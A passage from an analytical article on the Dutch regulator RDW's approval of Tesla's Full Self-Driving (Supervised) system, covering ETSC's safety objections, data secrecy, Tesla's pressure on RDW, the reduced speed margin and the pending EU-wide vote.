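Tesla's figures support that reading. By 24 August, the company had counted 12 collisions on FSD in the Netherlands and four other countries. Some or all of them could have happened outside the Netherlands, so they don't contradict RDW. But until RDW says what it counts, it is unclear whether the Dutch record supports the upper bound of 0.2.

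RDW could easily settle this by publishing the number of major collisions and the distance driven, since it now requires reports on FSD every month instead of every year. Tesla already publishes similar totals, so they can hardly be a trade secret.

### ETSC's objections and the replies

Six days after the approval, ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked RDW for its evidence. Above all, ETSC wanted proof of a benefit beyond AEB and lane keeping assistance, which European law already requires. It also asked whether RDW had tested FSD at night, how the car responds when a driver holds a phone, and how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use.

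ETSC told transport ministers in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) that the safety claim "must clear two bars": the system has to improve safety, and it must not introduce new risks. On the benefit, ETSC says that IIHS has not found convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. On the risks, it cites NHTSA's inquiries into FSD, the NTSB's findings on overreliance, and videos of FSD crossing solid lane markings in the Netherlands. It adds that Europe has no independent body like the NTSB to investigate if something goes wrong.

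The IIHS study is weaker support than ETSC suggests, because it covered older highway systems and couldn't rule out a benefit. But Tesla has the burden of proof because it is asking for an exemption, so missing evidence counts against it.

Tesla's best reply is its North American data, in which FSD has about half as many major collisions as manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. But RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are "NOT comparable". If so, neither the American collision rates nor the American investigations show whether the European version is safe. ETSC accepts that the versions differ but considers the investigations relevant, which is reasonable for a problem such as glare because both versions depend on cameras.

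RDW replies that using the system "correctly" contributes positively to road safety, and that the car monitors the driver strictly. The objection to Musk's 2016 condition for Autopilot applies here too, because the approval also covers people who use FSD badly. Strict monitoring should reduce misuse, but not mistaken trust in the car.

### From "safer than" to "at least as safe"

In April RDW said that FSD's monitoring of the driver made it "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it was saying that FSD is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". The second claim is weaker, since it would be true even if FSD were no safer than the rest, but it may be closer to the legal test, which requires equivalent safety. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reported that RDW offered no data for either claim.

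Neither version answers ETSC, because both compare FSD with other driver assistance systems instead of with a person driving a car that has AEB and lane keeping assistance. If BMW's lane centering prevents no crashes, an equally safe system may prevent none either. RDW compared FSD test cars with recent Teslas that lacked FSD, which is much closer to what ETSC wants, but it has kept the results secret.

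Collision counts can't be the basis for either claim. Even if all 1.8 million km in RDW's data were free of major collisions, the upper bound on the rate of major collisions would be 2.7 per million miles, over nine times the rate for manual driving. RDW must have relied mainly on its test runs, its assessment of the driver monitoring, and indirect measures of risk.

Tesla's indirect measures for Europe include AEB activations, hard cornering, rapid acceleration, honking and indicator use. The seven traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted thought honking and indicator use were poor signs of crash danger. They said hard braking is a better sign, but its relation to crash rates isn't well established. All seven said Tesla's European study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

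### Secrecy and pressure

RDW told Reuters that releasing its test documents would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Oliver Carsten, a professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why the testing and its results couldn't be public. RDW's argument is a plausible reason to withhold details of the software's design, but a much less plausible reason to withhold a pass rate.

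Other regulators have seen some of the data. Norway's road authority said the data it received from the Dutch "is not the same as what Tesla publishes on its website", and told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than the regulators' data do. This supports RDW's statement that it didn't rely on Tesla's advertising figures, but implies that the secret evidence is less favourable than the public claims. Finland's transport agency said FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted whether drivers could retake control after a sudden mistake.

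The emails that Reuters obtained for its October investigation are another reason to publish the results. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Tesla called a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work an "extremely high cost" and said it would withhold payment until it got an hour-by-hour breakdown. A week later, an RDW employee asked Tesla to suggest how the authority might "adjust or reduce the required effort". Tesla also argued that its own test reports should suffice without an inspector present, and RDW offered to watch some tests remotely.

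Five experts on the regulation of automated vehicles told Reuters that the exchanges raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine and doesn't compromise its independence. A dispute over a bill doesn't prove that the test was poor, and RDW didn't simply follow Tesla's timetable. When Tesla appealed to the public on X in November 2025, RDW said the company was due to show in February that FSD met the standards. Approval came only in April.

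An exchange about software updates may matter more. Tesla objected to a meeting on the subject, and an RDW employee answered that the authority didn't want to "dive too deep in technical details". In North America, FSD's collision rate off the highway fell by about 41% in the year after a major update. If an update can improve the system that much, another could make it worse, so tests from 2025 are weak evidence of how safe the software Tesla releases in 2027 will be. Monthly reports could reveal a large change, but only after customers had driven with the new software.

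Karremans has refused to pause or reopen the approval, as Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, reported in June.

### The speed margin and the new name

Public pressure has changed the product, however. FSD originally let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the posted limit. Tesla has cut that margin to 10%, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), and the setting now resets to zero each time the car starts. Above 130 km/h, the driver must hold the wheel, and warnings for inattention come earlier.

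The lower margin should make crashes less severe. In a 50 km/h zone, the old margin allowed 75 km/h and the lower one allows 55 km/h. A car braking hard on dry asphalt from 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres. After the same distance, a car that started at 75 km/h is still travelling at about 56 km/h, and one that started at 55 km/h is travelling at about 23 km/h.

Tesla had defended driving above the limit as keeping up with traffic. It examined 708 random European samples in which FSD was over the detected limit, and reported that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median speed of surrounding vehicles. This shows that FSD usually sped when other cars were speeding too. Matching their speed may avoid some risky overtaking, but it doesn't make hitting a pedestrian at 75 km/h less dangerous. The new cap also works only if the car detects the limit correctly. A Belgian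 safety group found in September that FSD often misreads speed limits, Claims Journal reported.

RDW has approved the changes and the European name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which will appear on the car's display and in the manual. The new name no longer implies that the car drives itself, but whether it makes owners watch the road more closely is unknown.

### The vote

Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval for their own roads. Lithuania did so first, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). By 2 December, Jakobi counted twelve countries, most recently Italy. Other regulators rely heavily on RDW's research, so these are not twelve independent tests.

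EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The responsible committee discussed FSD at two meetings without voting. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that the next meeting is the first with a possible vote on its agenda, and that its date has already moved twice.

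France had been one of the strongest critics, mainly over speeding and driver monitoring, but on 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said it would vote in favour. A minority can block approval only if it includes at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population. France has about 15% and Germany about 19%, so if both had opposed FSD, they would have needed only two more countries, which could be fairly small. Germany has not yet recognised the Dutch approval. The outcome remains open, since the Commission has written that everyone involved still thinks technical changes are needed before approval.

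The vote matters for other carmakers too. ETSC points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that if the exemption passes, Article 40 of the same law obliges the Commission to propose changing the general rules to match. ETSC therefore wants a public debate before any vote, and it supports a call by Britain and Japan to pause work on those rules while regulators gather evidence from European roads.

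If the member states reject FSD, the national approvals will lapse after six months. European customers would lose the system, and regulators would lose the main source of the evidence ETSC says is missing.
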